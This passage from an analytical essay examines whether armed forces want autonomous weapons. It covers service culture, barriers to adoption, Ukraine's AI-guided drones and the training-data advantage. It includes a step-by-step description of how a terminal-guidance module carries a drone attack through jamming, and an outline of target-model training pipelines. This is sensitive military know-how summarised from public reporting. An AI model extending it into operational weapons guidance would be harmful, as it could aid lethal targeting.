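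A service has a large say in which of its programmes get steady money. Scharre treats missing money as a symptom of culture, while Grant treats steady money as a separate cause of adoption. If pilots' preferences shape the budget, Grant's comparison will understate the effect of culture, even where culture was the main cause of slow adoption. Grant also left out the Army and drew many of his Navy interviewees from his own school, as he acknowledges.

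Grant argues, against Scharre, that much of what outsiders took for prejudice was practical resistance to badly designed equipment. The Predator could not fly in all weather, and nobody had properly planned its maintenance or training. If Grant is right, better drones should reduce the resistance. Scharre's view implies that they could increase it, because a drone that fights as well as a pilot threatens pilots more than one that only watches. It is impossible to tell from the record up to 2015 which view is right, since no service had yet fielded a drone that could replace a fighter pilot.

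### Gradual agreement in the Australian Army

Posen and Rosen both describe change as a fight that somebody has to win. In *Evolving towards military innovation*, Neads, Farrell and Galbreath (2023) found a quieter process in the Australian Army. They interviewed seventeen serving officers and one defence civil servant about AI in command and control, software that helps headquarters gather information, plan and direct units.

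The officers disagreed about AI, but both sides drew on their experience of digitisation. The Army had spent about two decades introducing digital radios and battle management software, with frequent trouble. One officer recalled a 2017 exercise at which the staff used the new system to brief their commander, who had ordered its use, but did the actual work without it. Sceptics expected AI to cause similar trouble. Enthusiasts hoped it would fix problems that digitisation had caused, for instance by restoring the freedom that junior commanders had lost to oversized headquarters. Both sides broadly wanted faster decisions. The Army therefore added AI to what it already had, and hired Microsoft to develop a tool that turns spoken radio messages into text. Close contact with the American and British armies, which had similar complaints and plans, reinforced this approach.

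The study has limits as evidence about weapons. It used a small group of officers chosen for their variety, and the Australian Army's research centre funded it. Software that transcribes radio messages does not kill anyone or take over an officer's command. One participant said commanders would be "even less comfortable if decisions are vested in machines", and several worried that the Army would use AI to save on personnel. Officers may accept AI that helps them much more readily than AI that replaces them.

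Gradual change could still weaken the claim that armed forces will be unwilling to build autonomous weapons. A service that would refuse to buy a fully autonomous drone might accept automatic navigation, then target recognition, then terminal guidance, because each one solves a problem its operators already have and can be adopted without anyone having to win a dispute over autonomy.

### Eight barriers, few of them reluctance

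*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in August, presents the American problem as much broader. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, drew on his own service and on interviews with defence officials, academics, people in the defence industry and members of Ukraine's armed forces. He chose autonomous drones as his case because he considers them among the hardest uses of military AI. He includes any drone, armed or not, that navigates, makes decisions on board and carries out complex operations without human control.

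He sorts the obstacles into eight overlapping classes and asks which of them would survive a total war against an opponent such as China.

| Barrier | An example Steckler gives | Effect of a major war, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection models small enough for a drone perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
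| Cultural inertia | The Army paired helicopters with an unsuitable drone for a decade | Officers would resist at first, then give way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed one purchase, one for the aircraft and one for its munition | Procedures would speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing surveillance drone | Among the first barriers to fall |
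| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | The worst shortages would last |
| Testing and evaluation | An uncrewed Navy helicopter flew a year after its contract, but took six more years to win clearance for operations | Tests would be faster, with some minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI software update in 2024 because he was unsure of it in combat | Still complex, however urgent the need |
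| Human oversight | Pilots waited between five minutes and an hour for permission to fire | Some steps would speed up, but commanders would probably keep their authority |

Only the cultural barrier comes mainly from services protecting what they know, although the captain's doubts and the demand for human permission also involve reluctance. The other barriers would slow down even a force that badly wanted autonomous drones. Slow adoption is therefore poor evidence of unwillingness.

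Steckler's main example of culture comes from his own branch. In Iraq in 2006 an Army task force teamed drones with Apache attack helicopters, and its commander reported that mission success rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The Army did not respond by giving drones a larger role. From 2014 it paired Apaches with the Shadow, an old surveillance drone, which it treated as an extra sensor for the helicopter crew. Asked in 2016 about investing more in uncrewed aircraft, the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre answered that the Army already had thousands, and that too many would start "taking away from manned platforms".

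The Shadow could not keep up with the Apache or fly in the same weather, and some units left theirs at home when they went to war. But the Army kept pairing the two aircraft until 2025, because it promoted people who persisted and reported success, and gave junior leaders few ways to say that the idea was failing. It named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the scheme. The same habits had kept the Army from giving drones a central role. Once a service had committed itself to autonomous weapons, they could keep it from dropping ones that worked badly.

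Replicator, which the Biden administration launched in 2023, had a different problem. Its leaders promised several thousand expendable autonomous systems within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. They had used the services' existing money to avoid creating a new bureaucracy, so the services insisted on their usual contracts and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Most of those delivered were Switchblades, a loitering munition that costs roughly $100,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed procedure, and Steckler also blames weak manufacturing. Both explanations could be true even if no one in the services disliked autonomy.

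Several of his remedies concern careers, much as Rosen's theory would suggest. He wants the services to train large numbers of AI specialists, put them in fighting units, and match their rank and pay to the difficulty of the work. The Army's drone operators are enlisted soldiers who still do menial duties, and its AI scholars are promoted less often than the Army average. He also recommends anonymous channels for reporting equipment that fails, and buying from small specialised firms and quickly dropping products that fail.

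However, he wants the Pentagon to do more testing. In May 2025 it cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent, and he thinks such cuts could slow adoption, because soldiers set aside equipment they do not trust. This argument is persuasive for complex weapons but applies less to the cheap drones of the war in Ukraine, where a soldier told him that if something goes bad, "we simply stop using it".

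### Whether reluctance prevents weapons or delays them

War has overcome this kind of reluctance more reliably than anything else. Some of Ukraine's most senior leaders at first resisted small attack drones, and later drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, because they looked low-tech. They gave in to demand from the front after Russia had gained an early advantage. Steckler expects American military culture to change in the same way in a major war, though perhaps too late to matter. Without that pressure, the delay can be very long. Nineteen years passed between the Army's success with drones in Iraq and the end of its Shadow experiment.

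For a particular weapon, a delay of that length can amount to prevention. The Navy's strike drone is the best example, since the Navy had working technology and chose to use it for something else. But ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and armed drones all entered American service despite the objections or indifference of people whose jobs they threatened. This record may overstate how often weapons overcome such resistance, because historians mostly study weapons that were adopted, and a weapon that a service quietly stopped in committee leaves little trace. Even so, the record contains no example of service identity permanently keeping out a whole class of useful weapons.

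Service identity has had a more lasting effect on which jobs machines are given. By 2014 the American services had embraced uncrewed systems for reconnaissance and bomb disposal but not for air-to-air combat, and the Army had banned the use of uncrewed vehicles to evacuate the wounded. Autonomous weapons will probably meet the least resistance where they take over work that no influential group of officers prizes. A cheap drone that searches for vehicles threatens few careers, so this second reason for military unwillingness gives the least protection against such drones, the weapons for which the claim of unwillingness matters most. Officers have more reason to resist an uncrewed fighter, at least until they can win promotion by commanding such machines, as they might in the planned Autonomous Warfare Command.

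## The case that armed forces want autonomy

Armed forces also have practical reasons to want autonomy. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, missiles arrive faster than people can react, every remotely flown drone needs a pilot, and armies at war run short of people. Software can ease each of these problems by taking over part of the job, but how much it must take over varies widely. For example, steering a drone onto a tank is a much smaller task than deciding which tank to attack.

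Ukraine is the main test, because both sides there fly drones in huge numbers and jam each other's. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, she found that the Ukrainian military's central aim is to replace soldiers in direct combat with autonomous machines. Ukraine had not written this aim into a formal strategy, but Bondar describes a broad consensus among commanders that already guided what they bought. This is an institutional preference for autonomy, the opposite of the preference assumed in the unwillingness claim.

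### Jamming and the radio link

A pilot steers a small first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching video from its camera. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies that carry the video and steering commands, and the pilot loses control. According to CSIS, Russian troops protect valuable vehicles and guns with portable jammers that have a range of 200 or 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt far wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones too, and hills and buildings can block the signal.

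A drone needs little autonomy to overcome a portable jammer. The pilot picks the target from outside the jammed area, and terminal guidance steers the drone over the last few hundred metres. According to Bondar, software in combat can recognise and lock on to a target from about one kilometre away on average, well outside a portable jammer's range. A jammer that covers several kilometres is harder to overcome, because the pilot may lose the video feed before the target comes into view. The drone then has to keep flying without the pilot's guidance until the link returns, or find a target by itself.

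Drones that fly deep into Russia must also navigate across a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border, where satellite navigation is unreliable. Ukraine's defence ministry says its AI-equipped drones compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). This replaces GPS, but the people who plan the flight still choose the target.

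Some units avoid jamming and keep full control by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands and cannot be jammed. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) reports that 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian drones use such cables, though it is unclear how anyone could have counted them reliably. If the figures are even roughly right, many units would rather keep a working link than let software fly the drone. But a drone can go no further than its cable, so cables do not solve the problem at long range.

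### From target lock to impact

Bondar describes a widely used guidance system, the VGI-9, which turns an ordinary FPV drone into a semi-autonomous weapon. An attack with it goes like this:

1. Before the flight the crew enters a PIN code, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use the guidance.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area while watching a display of signal strength. If jamming begins, the pilot switches on a cruise control, which holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jammed zone.
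3. The pilot looks for a target, checks it on an enlarged part of the picture and switches on the lock.
4. The software takes over the steering and dives at the selected point.
5. If the link still works, the pilot can nudge the drone towards a weak spot, such as thin armour. If the link has gone, the drone carries on alone.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a similar module in which one algorithm tracks the target in the video while another controls the flight. A separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the vehicle moves. The module costs about $50 to $100, including the camera.

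None of this software judges whether the object is a proper target, because the pilot has already done that.

The guidance is also fairly crude. It will probably hit a tank or a trench, but not at a chosen point. Manufacturers told Bondar that the VGI-9 can strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, written in 2025 or 2026, said that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Systems differ, and a manufacturer's best result may not be matched in front-line conditions.

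### How often guided drones hit

The most quoted figures come from Bondar's interviews, which put the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 percent with it. Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these numbers, but they are estimates by people who use or sell the equipment, not trial results. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated the figures when the report came out, but this is not additional evidence for them.

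Bondar puts the gain at three to four times, which fits only if unguided drones succeed about 20 percent of the time. If they succeed 10 percent of the time, the gain would be seven or eight times. Front-line operators told her that missions with cheap FPV drones mostly succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 percent. Guided drones would succeed only about 1.4 to 2.7 times as often as those skilled operators.

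She also reports that crews can often destroy a target with one or two guided drones instead of eight or nine ordinary ones. This is roughly what the hit rates imply, since a drone that succeeds one time in nine needs nine attempts on average, so it isn't separate confirmation. The comparison may also overstate the software's benefit because guidance works best against large targets such as tanks and artillery, and crews presumably use it mostly against those.

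More recent reports are better evidence of demand for AI targeting than of its accuracy. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the roughly two million drones it produced that year. The website Trench Art reports that AI targeting spread to first-person-view (FPV) drones on a large scale in 2025 and to medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. A defence source told the military publisher Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, which relays a Reuters report, quotes a pilot in the Kharkiv region who recalled hitting what looked like a tank about 20 kilometres away and said there was "absolutely no way" he could have done it unaided.

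A force that goes from thousands of such drones to tens of thousands in two years evidently wants them. Front-line units drove this growth during wartime as they looked for ways around jammers.

### Missiles and swarms

The ship's gun and Patriot's automatic mode show that speed requires more autonomy than jamming does. Both select targets by themselves but need very little discretion, because they look for a few kinds of fast-moving object.

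Cheap drones could create a similar problem by arriving in large numbers. *Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018), written by an Air Force major at the US Naval War College, describes an attack by thirteen explosive drones on two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Russian defences stopped it, although three drones exploded when they hit the ground. Heins calculates that if 1,300 drones had come and the defences had done equally well, 300 would still have exploded. He puts the price of a thousand small drones at around $1.5 million. A defender facing an attack of that size might want software to assign targets and fire.

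Ukraine has begun to automate its defence against the Shahed, a one-way attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. In 2026, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that an interceptor drone had destroyed a Shahed in a combat trial near Kharkiv, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. He said that software had handled 95 percent of the engagement, from launch to destruction. That percentage is a poor measure of human control, because the remaining 5 percent may include the decision to attack, but the announcement suggests that ministers are proud of automation.

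### Too few pilots, too few soldiers

If each drone needs its own pilot, a unit can fly only as many drones as it has pilots. Taking soldiers off the battlefield does not remove this limit. In December 2024, near Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones but no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, but people steered them remotely.

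One person could manage several drones and still approve every attack if the drones flew themselves to an area, avoided each other and alerted the operator when they found something. This may be realistic with ten drones, but with hundreds, requests would pile up, and the operator would have to approve them with almost no review or let the drones choose targets. The full benefit of numbers therefore depends on machines that select targets. At the time of Bondar's report, Ukraine had only run small experiments with swarms, groups of drones that communicate and coordinate their actions.

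Scarce manpower can be a reason for autonomy even if every drone still has a pilot. Flying an FPV drone by hand is difficult, and Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia. Bondar reports that people can learn to use the automated functions in thirty minutes to a day. Terminal guidance alone lets a mediocre pilot do what previously took an expert. Reducing the total number of people needed would take much more autonomy.

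Andrew Hill, a professor at the US Army War College, and Stephen Gerras, a retired colonel who also teaches there, expect manpower shortages to push Russia and China toward autonomy also. In "Beyond Belief", the last of three essays, they point to both countries' shrinking working-age populations (Hill and Gerras 2024). They add that authoritarian rulers fear coups and may prefer machines to soldiers who could turn on them, though the rulers' generals may well not share this motive.

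### Which drones choose their own targets

Many reports of "AI drones" leave out whether a person chose the target. In *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Bondar told Nover in early 2025 that Ukraine had not deployed "killer robots", at least not yet. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard gave a similar account in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, describing the technology as "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as automatic tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. Both are well placed to know, though a government that used such weapons might not disclose it.

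Even very long-range drones could depend on people to finish an attack. The Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of Ukraine's successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew parts of its route by itself, but its final approach was mainly manual when Bondar wrote. Its operators worked from plans of 15 to 20 pages that set out the target and the mission minute by minute.

Reports of drones that pick their own targets are weaker or more ambiguous:

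- Semafor states that Ukraine "reportedly" killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024. It names no source, and an AI-powered drone may only have followed a target that a pilot had marked.
- In June 2026 Semafor reported that AI-guided drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose targets when jamming prevented human control. This is a claim about self-selection, but a newsletter made it in half a sentence, and being able to choose is not the same as having done so.
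- Janes describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Its defence source confirmed that AI guidance and targeting were in wide use, but a planner could have assigned each munition a particular building or vehicle.
- SkyFall, a drone maker, has been quietly testing software in Ukraine that can single out people, according to a press report that The Lowdown Blog (2026) reposted. This is the most specific of the four, but it concerns tests.

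The Hornet is probably the most important of these cases, because it is used in large numbers and can fly more than 200 kilometres. If crews send it to an area to look for vehicles, Ukraine is already using thousands of autonomous weapons. However, one anonymous source is not enough to establish that crews use it this way.

There is less public evidence about Russian weapons. Russia has the same motives, since Ukraine jams Russian drones too. The best-documented case is the petrol station attack in Zaporizhzhia, where it is unclear whether the operators or the software selected the target. Russian announcements are weaker evidence. Heins reports that the arms maker Kalashnikov promised in 2017 to unveil a fully automated combat module that used neural networks, but he found no sign that it had done so. Russian officials also claimed that autonomous tanks had "outperformed" crewed ones, without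 revealing the tasks. These statements show that Russian suppliers expected their customers to find autonomy attractive.

There was similar doubt about an earlier attack, during the war in Libya. A United Nations report mentioned that attack and said it involved a drone that could operate autonomously but, according to WORLD's *Killer robots*, did not specify whether the drone was in autonomous mode or killed anyone.

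### Officers who would give up control

Some military writers want to delegate much more than terminal guidance. Heins argues that a weapon under constant supervision needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, hack or use to track the weapon. He read the 2012 version of the American Directive as effectively requiring such a link, and he wanted the requirement dropped. A weapon might still carry a passive antenna to receive an abort code. The enemy would then have no transmission to track, but could still jam the code.

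Heins answers commanders who fear losing control by pointing to mission command, which they already use. A commander explains the mission and its purpose, and subordinates act on their own judgment when they cannot ask for orders. Heins thinks commanders could come to trust machines in the same way, through training and testing, and accept that both soldiers and machines sometimes do unexpected things. The comparison is appealing because it treats autonomy as a form of command, but it is weakest on accountability, which Bradley raised.

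Heins, an advocate of autonomous weapons, would begin with defence. He writes that once commanders trust a swarm to protect an aircraft carrier, sending it against an enemy carrier would take "minimal reprogramming". But he recommends that the United States support an international ban on the offensive use of autonomous weapons, while keeping the ability to respond if another country breaks it.

Hill and Gerras go further. They first challenge the belief that human intuition is a safe basis for decisions in war. Expert intuition develops in predictable conditions, with plenty of practice and quick feedback, and they point out that war seldom offers any of these. The same shortage of clear feedback should make it hard to train machines for war, but they reply that newer AI systems can learn from few examples and that a machine can survive its mistakes.

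In their second essay, Hill and Gerras argue that keeping a human in the loop will fail in practice. They expect sensors and autonomous weapons to produce more decisions than people can handle, so overwhelmed officers will approve recommendations in bundles, accept whatever the software proposes, or change its settings without permission. In each case, the officer would officially be in the loop but actually be on the loop at best. Their example is Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One officer said he spent twenty seconds on each target and served only as a "stamp of approval".

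This is a strong argument against nominal control, and it matches Hawley's experience with Patriot, but it does not show that the machine should decide. In the Lavender case, the pressure came from Israel's own long target list, and a commander could have relieved it by approving fewer strikes. Hill and Gerras assume that commanders cannot slow the pace, which is more plausible in a war against an equally fast opponent.

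Hill and Gerras quote Frank Kendall, by then Secretary of the Air Force, on that kind of war: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall accepted that people could supervise the AI, but thought that trying to intervene would also mean losing. His view is far from Selva's, but Kendall was a civilian, and he was arguing about what war will require, not what officers want. Hill and Gerras similarly say that they "take no pleasure" in their conclusion and wish the question belonged to science fiction. They want the United States to lead in the technology partly so that it can negotiate limits from a position of strength.

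The Army War College itself has not reached a common view. In a podcast from War Room (2026), the college's online journal, faculty members Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf drew on numerous wargames to argue that AI handles data well but cannot master the art of command. They also warned against letting machines rush people into decisions. A student paper and three essays show that delegation has serious advocates in military education, but not that a service has adopted the idea, so Ukraine's purchases are better evidence of what a force wants.

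### From guidance to choice

Someone who doubts that armed forces want autonomous weapons can accept nearly everything above. Terminal guidance begins after a pilot has chosen the target. Navigation software only chooses a route. Missile defence systems select targets themselves, but those targets are missiles. Ukrainian commanders described to Bondar a future in which machines would do everything from gathering intelligence to flying the mission, while people would still decide whether to attack. On this reading, commanders want machines that carry out orders more reliably, and autonomy helps because it lets a drone continue its mission when jamming cuts it off from its operator.

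The long record of automatic air defence is also weaker evidence than it seems that armed forces want autonomous weapons. Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why a given input produced a given response, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains. Software that learns from examples can behave unpredictably in conditions unlike its training. A navy that trusts rule-based software to shoot down missiles may not trust learned software to search a town. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) think that time pressure in wars between smaller powers may favour hasty deployment of AI, but only if the gains in speed and capability outweigh the combatants' preference for reliable and predictable systems.

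The reply is that armed forces can move in small steps towards machines that choose targets, much as the Australian Army took up AI. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, plans to develop its products this way. Its first product steers a drone onto a target that a pilot has marked. The company then intends to automate bombing, target identification, navigation without GPS, and take-off and landing. Once it combines guidance, bombing and identification, it hopes that a pilot will only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, sells a module that detects vehicles and infantry and locks on to them. It is working towards drones that can search a specified zone and attack what they find without any communication.

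Much of the hardware stays the same from one step to the next. A pilot who now draws a box around a truck might next choose among boxes the software has drawn, and later have only a few seconds to reject a target it suggests. If jamming cuts the link during those seconds, someone must have decided in advance whether the drone attacks or turns away. If it attacked, it would be an autonomous weapon, at least for that flight. At the time of Bondar's report, Ukrainian law and policy did not define autonomous weapons, so no rule established when such a drone would need special approval.

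Bondar's explanation of why Ukraine lacks full autonomy also supports the reply. She attributes it mainly to immature technology rather than commanders' reluctance. If she is right, Ukraine should adopt more autonomy as the technology improves. She thinks that human control could later shift towards higher-level supervision. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicts that the human role will shrink by 2027, according to Euromaidan Press.

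Automating identification is a harder step to take than automating tracking, though. A tracking failure usually means losing a cheap drone, while a mistake in identification may kill civilians or the crew's own comrades, which commanders dread. As long as the pilot can see the target, commanders have a good reason to leave identification to a person, because approving the attack takes only a moment. That reason weakens when distance or wide-area jamming cuts the link before the target comes into view. The commander must then choose between a drone that searches for targets itself and no attack at all, and demand for fully autonomous weapons is most likely to appear in that situation.

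## The argument that training and fielding AI first brings an advantage

Jamming and heavy losses push Ukraine towards autonomy. An armed force at peace faces neither, but it might still build autonomous weapons if it believed that waiting would leave it behind for good. That belief depends on the training advantage. The argument from this advantage has four premises:

1. Training and using military AI improves it in ways that waiting does not.
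2. The improvement goes mainly to the force that does the work, and rivals cannot easily get it elsewhere.
3. The improvement is large enough to affect who wins.
4. Rivals who see this have to field similar weapons, whatever their officers would prefer.

Supporters have three mechanisms in mind. The first is a data loop, in which use in the field produces data, the data improve the system, and troops use the better system more. The second is copied skill. An AI system learns a skill once and its owner then installs it on every machine, whereas each human pilot has to learn it from the beginning. The third and most ambitious claim is that the country with the most capable general AI models, the kind behind chatbots, will gain decisive military superiority. A country can be strong in one of these ways and weak in another. Ukraine, for example, has combat data that the United States lacks, but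 it has none of the leading AI laboratories.

### The American strategy of January 2026

Hegseth made learning speed official policy on 9 January 2026 in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In the memorandum, he told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future in which "speed wins". "We must weaponize learning speed," he wrote, calling the length of each improvement cycle and the rate of adoption "decisive variables".

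He backed this with deadlines. Troops are to try AI tools in the field and report back within days, so that developers can keep "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, and the department will treat this as a main criterion in choosing suppliers. Any office that refuses a data request from the department's chief AI office must justify the refusal within seven days. One of seven lead projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulation and feed the results back into development. Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology firms to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.

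Hegseth also wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which could mean that AI behaves as its makers intend or that the offices involved agree, and he offered no evidence for the comparison. He also did not order any weapon that chooses its own targets. A supply-planning tool updated monthly would meet much of what he asked for. The strategy therefore shows that American civilian leaders believe in the training advantage, but it is much weaker evidence that this belief leads them to pursue autonomous weapons.

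Robert Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman, a strategist at the National Security Agency, think the strategy pursues the wrong kind of speed. In *From Data to Victory* (2026), they argue that a "good enough" model in the right weapon is worth more than the newest model. They criticize Hegseth for focusing on computing power and powerful models and thinking too little about which uses matter most or how successful experiments reach the troops. One of their examples is the target lock used in terminal guidance, which expensive weapons had used since the 1970s. Ukraine benefited from putting it on cheap drones when Russia was jamming them.

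### From drone footage to a trained weapon

The best-documented data loop is Ukraine's. More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air collecting many terabytes of footage a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. The defence ministry runs a platform called Avengers Labs, on which companies use such footage to train AI for weapons. УНІАН's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a Ukrainian news agency's summary of a *New York Times* report from November 2026, describes much of the process. It goes roughly like this:

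1. *Collection.* Reconnaissance and attack drones film the battlefield. Most of the platform's data come through DELTA, the software that Ukrainian forces use to manage the battle.
2. *Labelling.* Someone marks the objects in each picture as tanks, trucks, soldiers and so on. The platform holds more than five million marked frames, including tanks in winter and trucks at night.
3. *Training.* A company decides what its weapon should attack and assembles thousands or tens of thousands of images of that target. It trains its model in a "sandbox", an isolated computer system.
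4. *Testing.* The company counts how often the model raises a false alarm and how often it misses a target.
5. *Redeployment.* Once the model makes few enough errors, the company loads it onto the fire-control computer of a drone. The drone's missions can then supply new footage.

After the last step, a category on the platform's menu, such as tanks, becomes an option on the weapon's menu that a soldier selects before launch. Under the American Directive, such a drone is autonomous unless somebody then picks out the particular tank. УНІАН reports that most AI drones still need a pilot to confirm the target, but that Russia and Ukraine have both used small numbers of fully autonomous attack drones. This is more definite than the earlier reports of drones that pick their own targets, but it is a press account and gives no details of the attacks.

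The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* lists two of the most common uses for models trained on this data. One is terminal guidance. In the other, a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which leaves open whether the drone attacks without human approval.

Labelling footage is the bottleneck in training. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that raw footage is plentiful but clean, properly labelled footage is not, and that labelling and training are the most expensive parts of the work. In his experience, data quality matters far more than model quality. Merlin Hipp, who founded a German AI company working in Ukraine, put more weight on quantity and said his system had learned from "millions" of videos.

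It is harder to tell how much the loop has improved Ukraine's weapons. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that an AI system trained on the Avengers data processes over 100,000 video streams a month and detects 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time. If so, the system is very widely used, but the ministry gives no earlier detection rate for comparison, no false alarm rate, and no explanation of how it counted the targets that the system missed. It was also advertising the platform to companies at the time. The head of one company that used the platform claimed a rate of false signals below 5 percent, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, but he was describing training, not combat. The loop probably works, since more examples usually help machine learning, but the public figures don't measure the improvement.

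The loop does not require autonomous weapons, either. Ukraine built its collection almost entirely with drones that people fly. A pilot's decision to attack something also helps show how to label it. A force could get much of the benefit by flying many drones with cameras and recording what its pilots do. To learn what bad choices the software makes, the force would have to let it make choices, but these could be suggestions for a pilot to accept or reject.

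### What an extra year of data is worth

In many machine-learning systems, error falls as a power of the amount of training data, so that each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same proportion. A simple illustration shows what this means for a force that starts early. Suppose that

error = k × (amount of data)^(−0.2)

where k is a constant. The exponent of −0.2 is an assumption, and real systems vary. Twice the data then multiplies the error by 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, a cut of 13 percent. Ten times the data cuts it by 37 percent. Halving the error takes thirty-two times the data.

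Suppose two forces are alike except that one began collecting data a year earlier. The table shows how much lower the leader's error is under three assumptions about how their data grow. In all three, the follower has half as much data as the leader at the end of year two.

| End of year | Both collect at the same steady rate | Both double their data every year | Leader doubles its data yearly, follower adds 50 percent |
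|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 8% | 13% | 18% |
| 5 | 4% | 13% | 27% |
| 10 | 2% | 13% | 45% |

If both sides collect data at the same steady rate, the gap shrinks, because by the end of year five the leader has five years of data and the follower has four. If both sides double their data every year, the follower always has half as much and the gap stays at 13 percent. The gap widens only if the leader's data keep growing by a larger percentage than the follower's.

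Supporters of the data loop expect troops to use a better system more and so collect more data with it. This is plausible for a consumer product, since a better product attracts more customers. But an army's supply of combat footage depends mostly on whether it is at war and how many drones it can build. Ukraine's data have grown quickly because Russia invaded, and a country at peace could not match that growth just by writing better software. The link between a better system and more data is therefore probably weaker for armies than for technology companies.

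Old footage also loses value as the enemy changes its equipment and camouflage. Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's advantage lies in "the constant updating of data and imaging". In the extreme case, if only the past twelve months of footage were useful, two forces collecting at the same steady rate would be level by the end of year two, and an early start would give no advantage after that. A force collecting faster than its rival would still have an advantage, whenever it started.

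A 13 percent cut in error is also a modest gain. If the follower's software misses 30 of every 100 targets, the leader's misses 26. The difference helps over thousands of attacks, but by itself it would rarely decide a war. It matters more if commanders refuse to use software whose error rate is above some limit, because the leader then reaches that limit sooner.

### When data give an edge

CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner heads, studied American and Chinese data in *Messier than Oil* (2020). The title is a response to the popular comparison of data to oil. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, for example, had written that if data were the new oil, China was the new Saudi Arabia.

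CSET considered such comparisons too simple, because the total amount of raw data is a poor guide to any particular use. It found that a country gains an edge in an application by being the first to have relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. Commercial data, which China has in abundance, help little with weapons, because military AI needs data from the environment where it will operate. CSET added that newer methods might reduce the need for large amounts of real-world data, though it was unclear how well they would suit military work.

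The war in Ukraine supports the point about preparation. Russia and Ukraine film the same battlefield, but analysts who spoke to Euromaidan Press thought Ukraine was ahead in organising what it collects. Russia had nothing like Ukraine's DELTA, only a patchwork of systems, mostly for senior commanders. It had also relied on Western servers, and without them it struggled to store its footage.

Ukraine has used its head start mainly on narrow tasks. In early 2026 the government and the American company Palantir opened a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom. It focused at first on software that detects and intercepts enemy drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. In late November the government announced that it would merge the platform into Avengers Labs. By then, more than 150 developers had joined and had trained almost 400 interception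 models, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026). The number of models reflects developers' demand for the data and does not measure how many drones the models have brought down.

Even within one war, an advantage in one task may not carry over to another. A second National Guard developer, "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed at long range is a different problem from tracking a small quadcopter at 200 metres, and that tracking by daylight differs from tracking by heat at night. Each task needs its own training. A model trained to find Russian vehicles in snowy woods would presumably help little against ships in the Pacific.

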